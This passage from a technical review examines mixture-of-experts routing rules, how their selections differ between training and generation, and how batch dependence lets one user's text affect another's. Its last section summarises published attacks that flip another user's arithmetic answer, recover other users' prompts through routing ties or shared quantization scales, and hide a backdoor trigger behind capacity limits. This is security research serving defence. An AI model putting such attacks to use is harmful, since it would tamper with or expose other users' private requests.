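Router scores change quickly at the start of training, and a cutoff that needs thousands of steps to settle lags behind them. Most tokens then miss the cutoff, and the experts get too little training. Sun and colleagues therefore use ordinary expert choice for the first 4,000 steps while estimating the cutoffs. Their smaller model trained for about 19,000 steps, so for about a fifth of its training the selection rule depended on future tokens. However, a pool of half a million tokens can leak very little information per token.

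The paper calls the warm-up crucial, but its results only partly support this. The warm-up reduced the shortage of tokens early in training, but the final validation loss was 2.844 with or without it. The score on CORE, a collection of language tasks, was 19.9 with the warm-up and 16.9 without. But CORE is noisy at this scale. Two token-choice models with almost identical losses, 2.892 and 2.893, scored 15.9 and 18.0.

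A fixed cutoff also doesn't limit how many tokens pass it, so an expert can receive more than the hardware has memory for. During training, Sun and colleagues keep the number of tokens per expert between

(1 − C) · N/E and (1 + C) · N/E

with C = 0.5. For a batch of 524,288 tokens and 16 experts, that is between 16,384 and 49,152 tokens. The program drops the excess above the upper bound and pads the expert's input below the lower one.

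When an expert reaches the upper bound, the other tokens in the batch once again affect whether it processes a given token. The claim that the method removes this dependence is therefore not strictly true of training. Sun and colleagues report that experts rarely reach either bound after the warm-up, and they remove both bounds for inference.

### How well does it predict text?

The largest comparison used models with 2.4 billion parameters, about 560 million of them active for an average token, trained on 11.2 billion tokens of educational web pages. Expert Threshold reached a loss of 2.620, against 2.687 for token choice with a balancing penalty. This difference of 0.067 means that the Expert Threshold model gave the correct next token about 7% more probability on a typical prediction. Sun and colleagues estimate that token choice needed 1.6 times as many tokens to reach the same loss.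 With 575 million parameters, the losses were 2.844 for Expert Threshold and 2.892 for token choice.

The gain probably doesn't come from the cutoff itself. A 2.4-billion-parameter model trained with expert choice over pools of 256,000 tokens had a loss of 2.621 when it ran with stored cutoffs. Expert choice and stored cutoffs both let the number of experts vary from token to token, and stored cutoffs keep that benefit without comparing tokens.

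Token choice may also have been at a disadvantage because these models gave each token exactly one routed expert, besides a shared expert that processes all tokens. Using several smaller experts per token might narrow the gap, but the experiments don't test this.

The shared expert matters for Expert Threshold too, because a token can fall below every cutoff in a layer. Removing the shared expert and routing each token to an average of two experts instead of one raised the loss by about 0.02. Sun and colleagues suspect that tokens sometimes passed through early layers without any expert, leaving later routers with poorer information.

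### When the text doesn't fit the cutoffs

Expert choice fixes each expert's load and lets the cutoff vary between batches, whereas Expert Threshold fixes the cutoff and lets the load vary. Some of this variation is chance. Suppose a server generates text for 32 requests at once, and each expert accepts one token in 16. An expert then gets two tokens per step on average. If the decisions were independent, it would get none in about one step in eight, and five or more in about one in twenty. (Token choice has uneven loads too, so this is a cost only by comparison with expert choice.)

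A larger problem arises when a whole text differs from the training data, because experts specialise in different kinds of text. Suppose an expert accepts a sixteenth of the tokens in the training data but a quarter of those in computer code. In a 4,096-token program, it would have to process 1,024 tokens instead of 256. Tokens in an unfamiliar kind of text might instead score below most experts' cutoffs, so that few experts other than the shared one process them. Ranking tokens within the text would prevent both outcomes, because the cutoff would adapt to the scores of the tokens being ranked.

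Sun and colleagues measured which experts received code and maths tokens, but not how much quality drops when a cutoff fits the text badly. If the kind of text changes, an operator could estimate new cutoffs from a sample of the new text. The rule would still be causal as long as the sample excluded the text the model is processing.

Research on interpreting neural networks offers some evidence about poor fit. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a vector from inside a model as a combination of a few features out of a large learned set. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a version that ranks feature activations across a batch. For n vectors, it keeps the n · k largest activations and sets the others to zero, so a vector can have more or fewer than k active features. At inference, a fixed threshold θ replaces the ranking:

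θ = average over batches of the smallest activation that the ranking kept

This is the same quantity that Expert Threshold tracks, except that all features share one value. The similarity reflects a link between the two literatures. Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, took the names of his methods from the mixture-of-experts literature. In Feature Choice, each feature picks its highest-scoring tokens, as in expert choice. Mutual Choice ranks all token–feature pairs together, and Ayonrinde calls BatchTopK closely analogous to it.

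*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains with exact ranking, then replaces it with a threshold computed from training statistics. The paper describes the two forms as equivalent, but they can give different results on a given batch because the threshold doesn't fix the number of active features.

*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that the single threshold can let some features fire too often and others too rarely. JumpReLU autoencoders, which learn a separate threshold for each feature, performed better when many features were active, and the paper suggests that the separate thresholds are one reason. Expert Threshold avoids this form of the problem because it has a cutoff for each expert, but each cutoff still has to suit every kind of text.

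### Ranking against earlier tokens only

During generation, the online version of SeqTopK by Wen and colleagues ranks the newest token's scores against those of earlier tokens. It stores these scores in an Expert Cache, which grows by one row per token in each routed layer. At step m, the cache has m rows and the budget is m · K places. The newest token gets every expert for which its score is among the m · K highest in the cache.

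The cache is small because it holds one number per expert, whereas the key-value cache holds vectors with thousands of entries. In a test with OLMoE, peak memory rose from 18.21 to 18.35 GB, and speed fell from 141 to 139 tokens per second.

The rule is causal because it uses only the current token, earlier tokens and a fixed K. But it can't undo an expert's processing of an earlier token. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this, yet they also claim to guarantee that the total number of experts used in the first m steps "never exceeds" m · K, even though a text of just two tokens can exceed that limit.

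With K = 2 and eight experts, the budget is two after the first token and four after the second. Suppose the first token scores about 0.125 for every expert. It uses its two highest-scoring experts. The second token scores 0.25 for each of four experts and almost nothing for the rest. Those four scores are the highest in the cache, so the second token uses four experts, which brings the total to six against a budget of four. Ranking the complete text would have given the first token no experts, but its two have already run.

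Wen and colleagues' per-token limits don't prevent this, because they allow up to K + 2 experts, which is four here. The excess can also keep growing. If every new token's four best scores are slightly higher than all earlier scores, each token after the first uses four experts, and the total approaches twice the budget. With K = 8, the limit of ten experts per token keeps the excess below 25%.

Reversing the two tokens gives the opposite error. The token with four scores of 0.25 now comes first and uses two experts, because the budget at that step is two. At the second step, all four of its scores count in the ranking, including the two for experts it never used, so the uniform token gets no expert, or one if the program guarantees each token at least one. Together the tokens use two or three experts, below the budget of four.

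Wen and colleagues also say that the online version uses the same number of experts on average as the full ranking. This is true if every order of the tokens is equally likely, because the newest token is then equally likely to hold any place in the ranking and so gets K experts on average. But real text has a definite order, and Wen and colleagues found that the number of experts rose with position when the model worked on maths problems.

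A simple explanation for the rise is that the router gives later tokens higher top scores than earlier ones, perhaps because it learned to do so when whole sequences were ranked in training. The paper instead interprets the rise as a learned "banking mechanism", in which the model uses fewer experts on early tokens so that it can use more later. But the program keeps no record of how many experts it has used, so it can't carry unused budget forward. The first token of a text also always gets K experts, subject to the per-token limits, so a steady rise from there would exceed the total budget.

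The program could easily restore the guarantee by counting the experts used so far and giving token m at most m · K minus that count. In the first example, the second token would then get two experts instead of four. This rule would also be causal, but it would differ even more from the ranking used in training.

### Ranking the same position in different texts

A router can rank tokens exactly without depending on future tokens if each token competes only with tokens at the same position in other sequences. With 256 sequences and 16 experts, each expert takes 16 of the 256 first tokens, then 16 of the second tokens, and so on. Because each expert's load is fixed at every position, the model can't use more compute on the first token of a text than on later ones, whereas under Expert Threshold it does.

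The ranking needs other sequences in the batch. With only one request, each expert's capacity is a sixteenth of a token. Requests on a server also start at different times, so one may be at its 900th token when another is at its 12th. The program could rank the newest token from each request, which would still be causal within each text, but the model wouldn't have trained on such mixtures of positions. Sun and colleagues list these batching constraints among the method's drawbacks, along with its sensitivity to which sequences share a batch.

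Results from a related method suggest that the sensitivity matters in practice. When Wen and colleagues ranked token–expert pairs across whole batches, accuracy was highest at an evaluation batch size of 16 sequences per device, the same size used in training, and fell with larger batches.

### Routing one segment ahead

*Lory* (2024) avoids both comparisons by making one routing decision for each segment of text. It divides a sequence into segments of equal length, and the router uses the average vector of each segment to set the expert weights for the next. Every token in a segment therefore gets weights that depend only on text before that segment.

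The method also merges experts instead of selecting among them. For each segment, it multiplies each expert's parameters by that expert's weight and adds the results to form a single feed-forward network. Each token then passes through one network, so the work per token is constant. The whole operation is differentiable because no expert is switched on or off. The method merges once per segment because merging for every token would take too much computation.

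The first segment has no predecessor, so *Lory* computes that segment's weights from the segment's own average, with a stop-gradient applied to the average. The weights used for earlier tokens in the segment therefore still depend on later tokens. The stop-gradient prevents gradients from flowing through the average during training, but changing a later token still changes the average.

Routing ahead also delays the router's response to changes in the text. If a text switches from prose to code in the middle of a segment, the rest of that segment uses a network merged for prose. *Lory* trains on sequences that group similar texts together and calls this grouping crucial for training its router, presumably because one segment then gives useful information about the next.

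*Library of Layers (LoL)* routes by chunks for a different reason. Its experts include attention, so neighbouring tokens with different experts would compare queries and keys computed by different experts. In tests, this made training unstable. Choosing one expert for the whole text from its first token would be causal and consistent, but the choice couldn't take later tokens into account. *LoL* instead gives all tokens in a chunk the same expert and shifts the chunk boundaries from one depth to the next, so information can pass between neighbouring chunks.

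### Experts that do nothing

Ordinary token choice is already causal when experts have no capacity limit, but it gives every token the same number of experts. In *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity*, Kilian, Mkrtchyan and colleagues vary this number by adding null experts, which output zero and need no computation. A token uses one fewer real expert for each null expert it picks.

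The router produces one extra score for the null expert, and the program copies it M times. Each token then picks its k_max highest-scoring options. The null copies share one score, which acts as a threshold. Suppose a token may pick four options, its best real experts score 2.0, 1.2, 0.4 and 0.1, and the null score is 0.8. It picks the first two real experts and two null copies. If the null score were 1.5, it would pick only one real expert. The program rescales the weights of the chosen real experts to add up to 1, so the null picks don't shrink the output.

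Expert Threshold has a constant cutoff for each expert, whereas the router here computes a new cutoff for each token and applies it to all experts. Neither cutoff depends on other tokens.

A training penalty controls the average amount of computation. It encourages the router to use all options equally, counting each null copy as a separate option. To make a fraction ρ of the picks real, with N real experts, the number of copies is

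M = N · (1 − ρ) / ρ

With 64 real experts, ρ = 0.5 requires 64 copies and ρ = 0.25 requires 192. The average is then k_max · ρ real experts per token. The penalty uses statistics from many tokens, but it affects only how the weights change, not which experts a token gets in the current pass. It also doesn't enforce the average. The only firm limit is k_max real experts per token.

Kilian and colleagues tested the method on models that process images and text. They kept the average at two real experts per token and raised the number of picks. Training loss kept falling, but benchmark scores peaked when about half of the picks were real. With eight picks per token, a quarter of them real, scores were below those of ordinary token choice.

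The loss result is expected because a router that selects four experts can reproduce ordinary two-expert routing by always choosing two real and two null experts. The decline on benchmarks is harder to explain. At the highest sparsity, more than 60% of tokens used no real expert in a layer.

At the safer setting, the gains lasted through a run of 209 billion tokens. Compared with always using four experts, picking eight options with half of them real raised the average score from 85.9 to 87.2 on reading text in images and from 69.8 to 71.9 on counting objects. Image tokens are much more repetitive than text tokens, so these gains may not carry over to text-only models.

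### Balancing experts with past loads

The bias method of Wang and colleagues solves a narrower problem. It keeps the number of experts per token fixed and evens out how many tokens each expert receives. Each expert has a bias b(i), and a token picks the K experts with the highest values of

s(t,i) + b(i)

where s(t,i) is the router score. After each training batch, the program lowers the bias of every expert that received more than the average number of tokens and raises the bias of every expert that received fewer. Each change has the same size, 0.001 in their main experiments.

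Suppose a token scores 0.60 for expert 1 and 0.55 for expert 2, and the experts' biases are −0.04 and +0.03. The sums are 0.56 and 0.58, so the token goes to expert 2. The program then multiplies that expert's output by the original score of 0.55, because the bias affects only the choice.

The biases have to come from earlier batches. If the program adjusted them using loads from the current sequence, a later token could increase an expert's load and push an earlier token to a different expert. Wang and colleagues avoid updating from the current sequence for this reason. After training, if a server kept adjusting biases or cutoffs while handling requests, one user's text could affect the routing of the next user's, even if the two never shared a batch.

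In the one-billion-parameter model, the busiest expert's load over the validation set was 72% above average with a balancing penalty and 4% above average with biases. Perplexity also improved slightly, from 9.56 to 9.50. In the three-billion-parameter model, the excess load fell from 52% to 4% and perplexity from 7.97 to 7.92. These load figures cover a large set of text, and the load is less even within individual batches, especially small ones.

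Sun and colleagues point out that a bias and a cutoff are closely related. Each is a single number per expert that training adjusts to even out the load, and lowering a cutoff has much the same effect as raising a bias. But Expert Threshold tests each expert's score separately, so a token can get any number of experts, while the bias method compares the adjusted scores with one another and always picks K experts. In Sun and colleagues' smaller models, the bias method had a loss of 2.898, no better than token choice without any balancing and 0.054 worse than Expert Threshold.

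The table compares the rules as they run during generation, with no capacity limit and with all cutoffs and biases frozen. For reference, it also includes expert choice, which works on a complete text.

| Rule | Future dependence | Batch dependence | Control of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert choice | yes | yes, if the pool spans sequences | exact load for each expert; varies by token |
| Auxiliary predictor | no | no | average only |
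| Expert Threshold | no | no | average only, if the text resembles the training data |
| Online SeqTopK | no | no | at most K + 2 experts per token; total can exceed m · K |
| Ranking at the same position | no | yes | exact load for each expert at each position |
| *Lory* | only within the first segment | no | one merged network per token |
| Null experts | no | no | at most k_max experts per token; average set by a training penalty |
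| Token choice with biases | no | no | exactly K experts per token; loads even on average |

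## How much is lost between training and generation?

When a predictor, a stored cutoff or a cache of earlier scores replaces the ranking, the model uses a different selection rule than it did in training. One experiment varied the number of sequences in the selection pool and then made this switch. The loss barely changed if the pool had held four or more sequences, but it got noticeably worse if the pool had held only one. That result, like most of the others, was measured on existing text, and there is much less evidence about long texts that a model writes itself.

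### Where the loss comes from

The most obvious cause is wrong selections, since the program may process a token that the ranking would have skipped, or skip one that it would have processed. In the noise test by Lin and colleagues, wrong selections alone were enough to remove a Mixture-of-Depths model's lead. The loss can be attributed to them because all but about 0.5% of the selection still came from ranking the whole batch, which preserved the information that ranking could leak.

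The amount of compute can also change, because a cutoff or a predictor doesn't fix the number of selected tokens. In the Expert Threshold model of Sun and colleagues, each expert accepted about 6.5% of tokens after the warm-up against a target of 6.25%, which is 4% more work than planned. The share can be much further from the target on a single text. Bae (2025) warns in *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* that varying the computation per token can slow down batched inference, even though it is meant to save work.

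With a stored cutoff, these two problems involve the same tokens. If the stored cutoff is lower than the one the ranking would have set, the expert gets all the tokens it should, plus some extras. If it is higher, the expert only misses tokens. A predictor can include extra tokens and miss others at the same time, and still process the right number.

A model can also lose leaked information that it had relied on. *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* attributes the mismatch to this reliance but doesn't measure it. Losing the information can leave a model worse off than one that never had it. Take the earlier example in which an expert processes "very" only when "bad" comes next, and suppose "good" and "bad" are equally common. A model without this hint gives each word a probability of 50%, for a loss of 1 bit. A model with the hint might give the right word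 95%, for a loss of 0.07 bits. If the program always runs the expert during generation, the second model gives "bad" 95% every time. Its loss is then 0.07 bits when "bad" is right and 4.3 bits when "good" is right, or 2.2 bits on average.

Finally, these errors affect later layers and later tokens. The next router scores a vector unlike those it was trained on, and the key-value cache carries the difference to every later position. When the model generates text, any word changed by an error also becomes part of the input for later steps.

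### The effect of pool size

Sun and colleagues trained 575-million-parameter models with expert choice, using four pool sizes, and evaluated them with stored cutoffs.

| Tokens in the training pool | Sequences in the pool | Training loss (ranking) | Evaluation loss (cutoffs) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1 | 2.874 | 2.910 | 0.036 |
| 8,192 | 4 | 2.844 | 2.845 | 0.001 |
| 65,536 | 32 | 2.836 | 2.841 | 0.005 |
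| 524,288 | 256 | 2.840 | 2.843 | 0.003 |

A gap of 0.036 means the model gives the correct next token about 3.5% less probability on a typical prediction. For the larger pools, the reduction is at most 0.5%.

The training loss is a running average over training batches, and the evaluation loss comes from held-out text, so part of any gap could be due to the texts themselves. That part is probably small, because the models used 10 billion tokens from a collection of 100 billion and were unlikely to see the same text often enough to memorise it. The Expert Threshold model, which uses cutoffs in both training and evaluation, also had closely matching losses. The three small gaps don't follow the order of the pool sizes, and differences of a few thousandths are probably too small to interpret, but the gap of 0.036 is clearly larger.

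At evaluation, the model with the smallest pool had a loss 0.067 higher than the model with the largest. About half of this difference (0.034) was already present in training, and the other half appeared with the switch to cutoffs. The switch also changes the comparison with token choice, which had an evaluation loss of 2.893 without any balancing. The model with the 2,048-token pool had a training loss below that figure but an evaluation loss above it.

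On CORE, the collection of language tasks, the model with the smallest pool scored 17.9 and the one with the largest scored 19.9. Sun and colleagues cite this as further evidence of mismatch. But the models with the two middle pools scored only about 18.8, even though their loss was almost the same as the largest-pool model's, so about one point of the difference may be noise. There is also no CORE score with ranking for comparison.

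The experiment can't show how much each of the four causes contributed to the 0.036. Finding out would require running the same model on the same held-out text twice, once with ranking and once with cutoffs. Replacing the later text while keeping the ranking would then show how much of the difference came from leaked information.

### Why the cutoff varies less in a large pool

With 16 experts, an average of 6.25% of tokens score above an expert's stored cutoff. In a pool of 2,048, that is 128 tokens. If the tokens were independent, the number would typically vary by about 11 either way:

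√(2,048 · 0.0625 · 0.9375) ≈ 11

This is 8.6% of the expert's places. In a pool of 524,288, the expected number is 32,768 and the typical variation is 175, or 0.5%. The typical variation grows in proportion to √N, so as a share of the pool it shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

Ranking turns this variation into movement of the cutoff. If 139 tokens in the small pool score above the stored cutoff, the ranking keeps only the best 128, so its own cutoff must be slightly higher. How far it moves depends on how closely the scores are packed:

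spread of the cutoff ≈ √(p · (1 − p) / N) / f

Here p is the fraction of tokens the expert accepts, and f is the density of scores near the cutoff, meaning the share of tokens per unit of score. Neither depends on the pool size N, so the variation in the cutoff is proportional to 1/√N, and making the pool four times as large halves it.

Tokens in the same text aren't independent, since a program contains mostly code and a recipe mostly cooking terms, so the cutoff of a one-sequence pool varies more than in this calculation. The same rule still applies across unrelated texts, so the average over four of them varies half as much as one text does.

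Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to this noise and write that it becomes extreme at inference, when the batch size is 1. But their evaluation uses stored cutoffs, which don't vary, so the noise occurs only in training. The model was trained with a cutoff that changed from text to text and then evaluated with a fixed one.

Noise alone also doesn't explain the numbers very well. Tokens close to the cutoff probably matter least, so the damage should grow roughly with the square of the cutoff's deviation. Halving the deviation would then cut the gap to about a quarter, from 0.036 to 0.009, but the measured gap at 8,192 tokens was 0.001. Leaked information could explain the faster fall, because in the larger pool a sequence supplies only a quarter of the scores that set the cutoff, and the other three sequences add noise. The leak could also be large enough to account for the gap at 2,048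 tokens, which is only 0.05 bits per token. With 11 routed layers and 16-bit cutoffs, the limit on the leak is about 1.4 bits per token. But this is a rough argument from one run per pool size.

The model with the 2,048-token pool also gave more experts to tokens with a high prediction loss, a pattern that was much weaker with an 8,192-token pool. Its routing of the same tokens changed more between checkpoints than the Expert Threshold model's did. With a 65,536-token pool, the amount of change was close to that of Expert Threshold.

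### Why did chunks of 512 tokens have such a low loss?

The smallest pool had the highest training loss in this sweep but the lowest, by about 10%, in the chunk experiment by Wang and colleagues. The two results are compatible because the smallest pool in the sweep was a whole training sequence, while the 512-token chunk was a quarter of one. At 2,048 tokens, a full sequence, Wang and colleagues saw no unusual drop in loss either.

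A smaller pool raises the loss by making the experts' quotas more restrictive, but lowers it by making leakage easier. The quotas seem to have the larger effect at 2,048 tokens, and leakage at 512. The models also differed. The one in the chunk experiment had two billion parameters and trained on ten times as many tokens, so it had more opportunity to learn to use the leak.

Nobody has reported how the model with 512-token chunks performs with cutoffs or predictors. If it lost only its 10% advantage, its loss would rise by about 0.2 in the table's units, six times the largest gap there. The "very" example suggests that the rise could be greater, because the hints would become misleading. Choosing a model by training loss would therefore favour the one whose loss is likely to rise most after the switch.

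### Position in the text

The first token of a text went to about ten of the 16 experts in the model with the 2,048-token pool, but to only about two under Expert Threshold. Adding or removing ten experts at one position hardly changes the total budget, which averages 2,048 expert uses per layer for the whole sequence. But every later token can attend to the first one. If the number of experts the first token gets depends on how the rest of the text scores, its vector could carry a summary of the later text to every position, though nobody seems to have tested this.

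The online version of SeqTopK by Wen and colleagues has a different problem with position, because its pool grows with the text. By the 1/√N rule, the cutoff varies about 11 times as much at the 16th token as at the 2,048th. Wrong selections should therefore be concentrated near the start, and later tokens can still attend to the results. A prompt reduces the problem if its scores fill the cache before the model starts generating.

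Wen and colleagues also considered whether early tokens might take too many experts because no later tokens compete with them. They cite the rise in expert use over the course of maths answers as a sign that the model instead saves its budget for later tokens. But the rise compares early tokens with late ones, not with what the same early tokens would have received under the full ranking. If scores rise along the text, the full ranking would have given the early tokens even fewer experts, so they would in fact be getting too many. The full ranking and the ranking over tokens so far use the same pool only at the last token.

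Pretraining may have added another difference. Wen and colleagues packed several documents into each sequence and used attention masks to keep them independent. They mention ranking each document's tokens separately only as a possibility. Without that step, tokens from unrelated documents competed for experts during training, which doesn't happen when a model generates a single text.

### Longer answers

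If errors build up during generation, they should affect longer answers more. Wen and colleagues grouped answers to maths problems by length and compared their online SeqTopK model with ordinary token choice.

| Answer length in tokens | Token choice, % correct | SeqTopK, % correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 50 | 60.48 | 63.72 | +3.24 |
| 50–99 | 51.78 | 52.99 | +1.21 |
| 100–149 | 33.71 | 35.41 | +1.70 |
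| 150–249 | 25.08 | 25.04 | −0.04 |
| 250 or more | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |

The SeqTopK paper claims that SeqTopK performs better at every answer length, but its figures show a lead only up to 149 tokens. The lead may disappear in longer answers because errors accumulate, or because those answers belong to harder problems, which neither model solves often. Each length group may contain different problems for the two models, because the grouping depends on the length of each model's own answers. Answers of a few hundred tokens are also too short to show what happens over several thousand.

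Another of their tests better isolates the effect of changing the routing rule. They switched a model fine-tuned with ordinary token choice to online SeqTopK without further training. Its average score fell from 29.74 to 29.34, with small declines on all five tasks. This model had never trained with a ranking across tokens, so it had no leaked information to lose. The test therefore mainly measures the combined effect of wrong selections, a changed budget and inherited errors, which was small. OLMoE, the model they used, normally gives each token eight of 64 experts, so gaining or losing one or two changes only part of the layer's output.

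### A different batch size

In what Wen and colleagues call BatchTopK, token–expert pairs from a whole batch compete, so the mismatch also depends on how many texts the program processes together. Accuracy peaked at the training batch size and fell as the evaluation batch grew, and BatchTopK didn't consistently beat ordinary token choice. The main comparison reports BatchTopK's scores at its best evaluation batch size, which overst
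ates how well it would do at an arbitrary one.

If noise during evaluation were the main problem, a larger batch should have helped by making the cutoff steadier. The decline makes more sense if a model adapts to the amount of competition it had in training. This explanation also fits the model that trained on single sequences and got worse with fixed cutoffs, because a fixed cutoff behaves like an extremely large pool and makes competition steadier than it was in training.

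There may be no single batch size that suits a deployed model. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned OLMoE with 16 texts per device for maths, eight for code and four for summaries and legal questions. A server's batch also changes whenever a request arrives or finishes. During generation, 16 texts supply only 16 new tokens per step, far fewer than in training, where all the tokens in the complete texts compete. The appendix on batch size doesn't explain how BatchTopK handles generation.

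### Existing text and free generation

Most studies of the mismatch measure loss on existing text. At each position, the model gets the real preceding text, whatever it predicted earlier, and is scored on the probability it assigns to the real next token. A wrong selection can affect later predictions through attention, but it can't change the text.

Raposo and colleagues tested their predictor this way on held-out sequences, and Sun and colleagues tested stored cutoffs the same way. CORE adds multiple-choice, schema-matching and language-modelling tasks, but not long free-form answers. Wang and colleagues' chunk experiment measured training loss with the ranking in place, so it shows what a model can gain from leakage but doesn't measure how much worse the model performs during generation.

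Lin and colleagues measured perplexity on existing text and images, and tested their models on commonsense questions by scoring supplied answers. With auxiliary routers, their two models with eight experts averaged 54.8% and 54.2% on those questions, against 52.4% for the ordinary model, so the expert layers remained useful after the switch to auxiliary routers. Lin and colleagues omitted generation scores because their models had not trained enough to produce meaningful ones.

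The main tests by Wen and colleagues are the exception. Their fine-tuned models wrote maths solutions, programs, summaries and legal answers. SeqTopK raised the average score from 29.7 to 31.5 with eight experts per token, so any mismatch was smaller than the method's benefit on these tasks. The result doesn't show how large the mismatch was, because the comparison is with a different model.

Free generation can also hide errors that loss on existing text would reveal. In the "very" example, the model's average loss on real text is 2.2 bits, which is easy to notice. When the model writes, it produces "very bad" 95% of the time. Each sentence may read well, even though the model now uses "good" less often than the people who wrote its training text.

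The ranking needs the complete text, so no one can generate the same answer under both rules and compare the results. But once the answer is finished, a program can rank its tokens and measure the share of selections at each position that would have been different. If that share rises along the text, errors are probably accumulating, but if it is highest at the start and then falls, the more likely cause is the small pool of tokens early in the text.

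## Can one user's text change or expose another's?

When a server batches requests from different people, batch dependence lets one person's text affect another's answer. Researchers have shown this in two laboratory attacks. One changed the answer to an arithmetic prompt, and the other recovered short messages almost perfectly. Both used modified versions of a public model, because the released version neither limits its experts' capacity nor ranks tokens across requests. Nobody seems to have demonstrated either attack on a live service. However, some recent methods for speeding up servers make ordinary token-choice models batch-dependent again.

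### From interference to leakage

*Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) defines isolation between users as non-interference, which means each user's output depends only on that user's own input. Competition for places in an expert breaks this rule.

If Alice's token takes the last place in an expert from Bob's, she may change his answer without ever seeing it.

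The same competition can reveal something about Bob's text, because his token's score can decide whether her token gets the place. If she knows what her output would be in each case, she can tell which occurred. Each such comparison gives her at most one bit, so she needs many to recover a whole message.

### Changing another user's answer

Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, tested interference on Mixtral-8x7B, an open model that sends each token to two of eight experts per layer. The released model has no capacity limit and isn't vulnerable, so they added a limit and filled each expert's buffer in batch order.

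The target prompt was a request to solve 1+1. It always came last in a batch of eight, and the attacker controlled the other seven texts. Before the attack, the model gave "2" a probability of 25.9% and "1" about 20%. An automated search looked for attacker texts that would make "1" more likely than "2". When each expert had room for 38 of the batch's 96 tokens, the search found texts that filled one expert's buffer. The target lost its only place in that buffer, which also changed its routing in later layers, and "1" became the most likely answer.

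They repeated the search with other buffer sizes. The capacity factor in the table takes the two experts per token into account.

| Places per expert, as a share of the batch's tokens | Capacity factor | Wrong answer? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | yes |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | yes |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | no |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | no |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | no |
| 1.0 | 4.0 | no |

The capacity factor of 1.05 that Riquelme and colleagues used in training lies within the range where the attack worked. The attack's failures at factors of 0.5 to 0.8 don't prove that those buffer sizes are safe. At 0.8, each expert has 77 places and the attacker has 84 tokens, so the attacker could fill a buffer if enough of those tokens chose the same expert. Only a buffer with room for the whole batch rules this out, because a token can take at most one place in each expert.

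However, the target was easy, because the correct answer led by only about six percentage points and the model had not been trained to follow instructions. The search failed when the target came first in the batch. Hayes and colleagues also reused the attacker's texts against two other arithmetic prompts and changed the model's answer to one of them. They describe the experiment as a toy setting and say the practical risk is unclear.

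Capacity limits can also hide behaviour from testers. *Capacity Overflow* (Zou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) showed this with image classifiers that had a hidden trigger. The trigger worked 76–87% of the time in batches of 128, but less than 9% of the time in batches of 32 or fewer.

### Recovering another user's message

In *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) used the first two blocks of Mixtral and replaced token choice with expert choice across the batch. Their attack relied on how the program breaks ties. When two tokens have the same score and an expert has room for only one, the program picks by order in the batch. An attacker's token that matches the victim's can therefore be routed differently from one that doesn't, and the attacker can see the difference in their own output.

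The secret messages were the 1,000 most common English words, split into letters. The attack recovered 996 of them in full, and 4,833 of the 4,838 letters. It needed up to about 100 queries to the target model per letter on average, and many more to the attacker's own copy. An attacker who already had a guess at the complete message could confirm it with only two queries to the target.

The attack depends on three strong assumptions: the attacker has full access to the model's weights, controls where their own text and the victim's sit in the batch, and can have the server process the victim's message repeatedly alongside the attacker's texts.

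The test was also easier than a real attack would be. Each guess came from 27 symbols, while Mixtral's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. The number of queries grows in proportion to the number of candidates, so trying the full vocabulary blindly would take about 1,200 times as many queries, or some 120,000 per token. Yona and colleagues also rounded some of the model's values to five digits to produce ties.

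The work on the attacker's copy grows even faster. With eight experts in each of two layers, a token has 2^16, or about 65,000, possible routes. With ten layers, it would have 2^80. According to the paper, the attack is infeasible against real systems at present, but better methods could greatly reduce the work required.

### Do these conditions hold on real servers?

An attacker can easily get a copy of the model if its weights are public. Controlling the batch is harder because the server groups the requests. Küchler and colleagues point out that this makes it difficult to target a particular person, although an attacker could still interfere with whoever happens to share the batch. The second attack also requires the victim's message to be resent, which is probably a bigger obstacle because people normally send a message once.

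Both attacks also require a model in which tokens from different requests compete. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing mixture-of-experts models often run without dropping tokens. If such a model uses ordinary token choice, neither attack can work.

The best evidence of leakage in widely used software comes from quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer digits to save memory and time. Some programs set the rounding scale from the largest and smallest values in the whole batch, so the scale, like a cutoff in expert choice, depends on everyone's text. *Quantamination* (Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) found that vLLM, a popular serving program, does this by default in one of its 8-bit modes. SGLang, another serving program, offers it as an option.

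In tests with one attacker and one victim per batch, this attack recovered 99.6–100% of the victim's tokens in the runs that finished within four hours. If the model is public, the attacker has to share a batch with the victim only once and can do the rest on a local copy. So leakage across a batch doesn't always require resending the victim's message, although the attack on expert choice did.

However, the largest language model in these tests had only 135 million parameters. Foerster and colleagues also sent the same short prompt 20 times to a hosted Llama model, with random word choice supposedly turned off. The probabilities it returned still varied, and this noise could hide the small differences the attack must detect. Computing a separate scale for each token removes this form of leakage. Many serving programs already do this in other modes, and it can be faster.

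### Faster serving can bring the dependence back

Token choice without a capacity limit keeps users' outputs separate only if the server doesn't change which experts each token chooses, and operators have a financial reason to change them. When a model generates text for a moderate number of requests, an expert layer spends most of its time loading expert weights from memory. A token in Qwen3-30B uses 8 of 128 experts, but 16 tokens choosing evenly at random would use about 82 in total. *XShare* (2026) reports that batches of 32 and 64 tokens use 62% and 95% of all experts, respectively.

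*Opportunistic Expert Activation* (Oncescu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of experts the server must load by letting tokens share them. Each token keeps its few highest-scoring experts, then fills its remaining places only with experts the server has already loaded for other tokens in the batch. If each token is guaranteed three experts, up to five of its eight depend on other requests. In Qwen3-30B, with at most 16 requests at a time, the method cut the time spent in expert layers by 39% without a statistically significant loss of accuracy.

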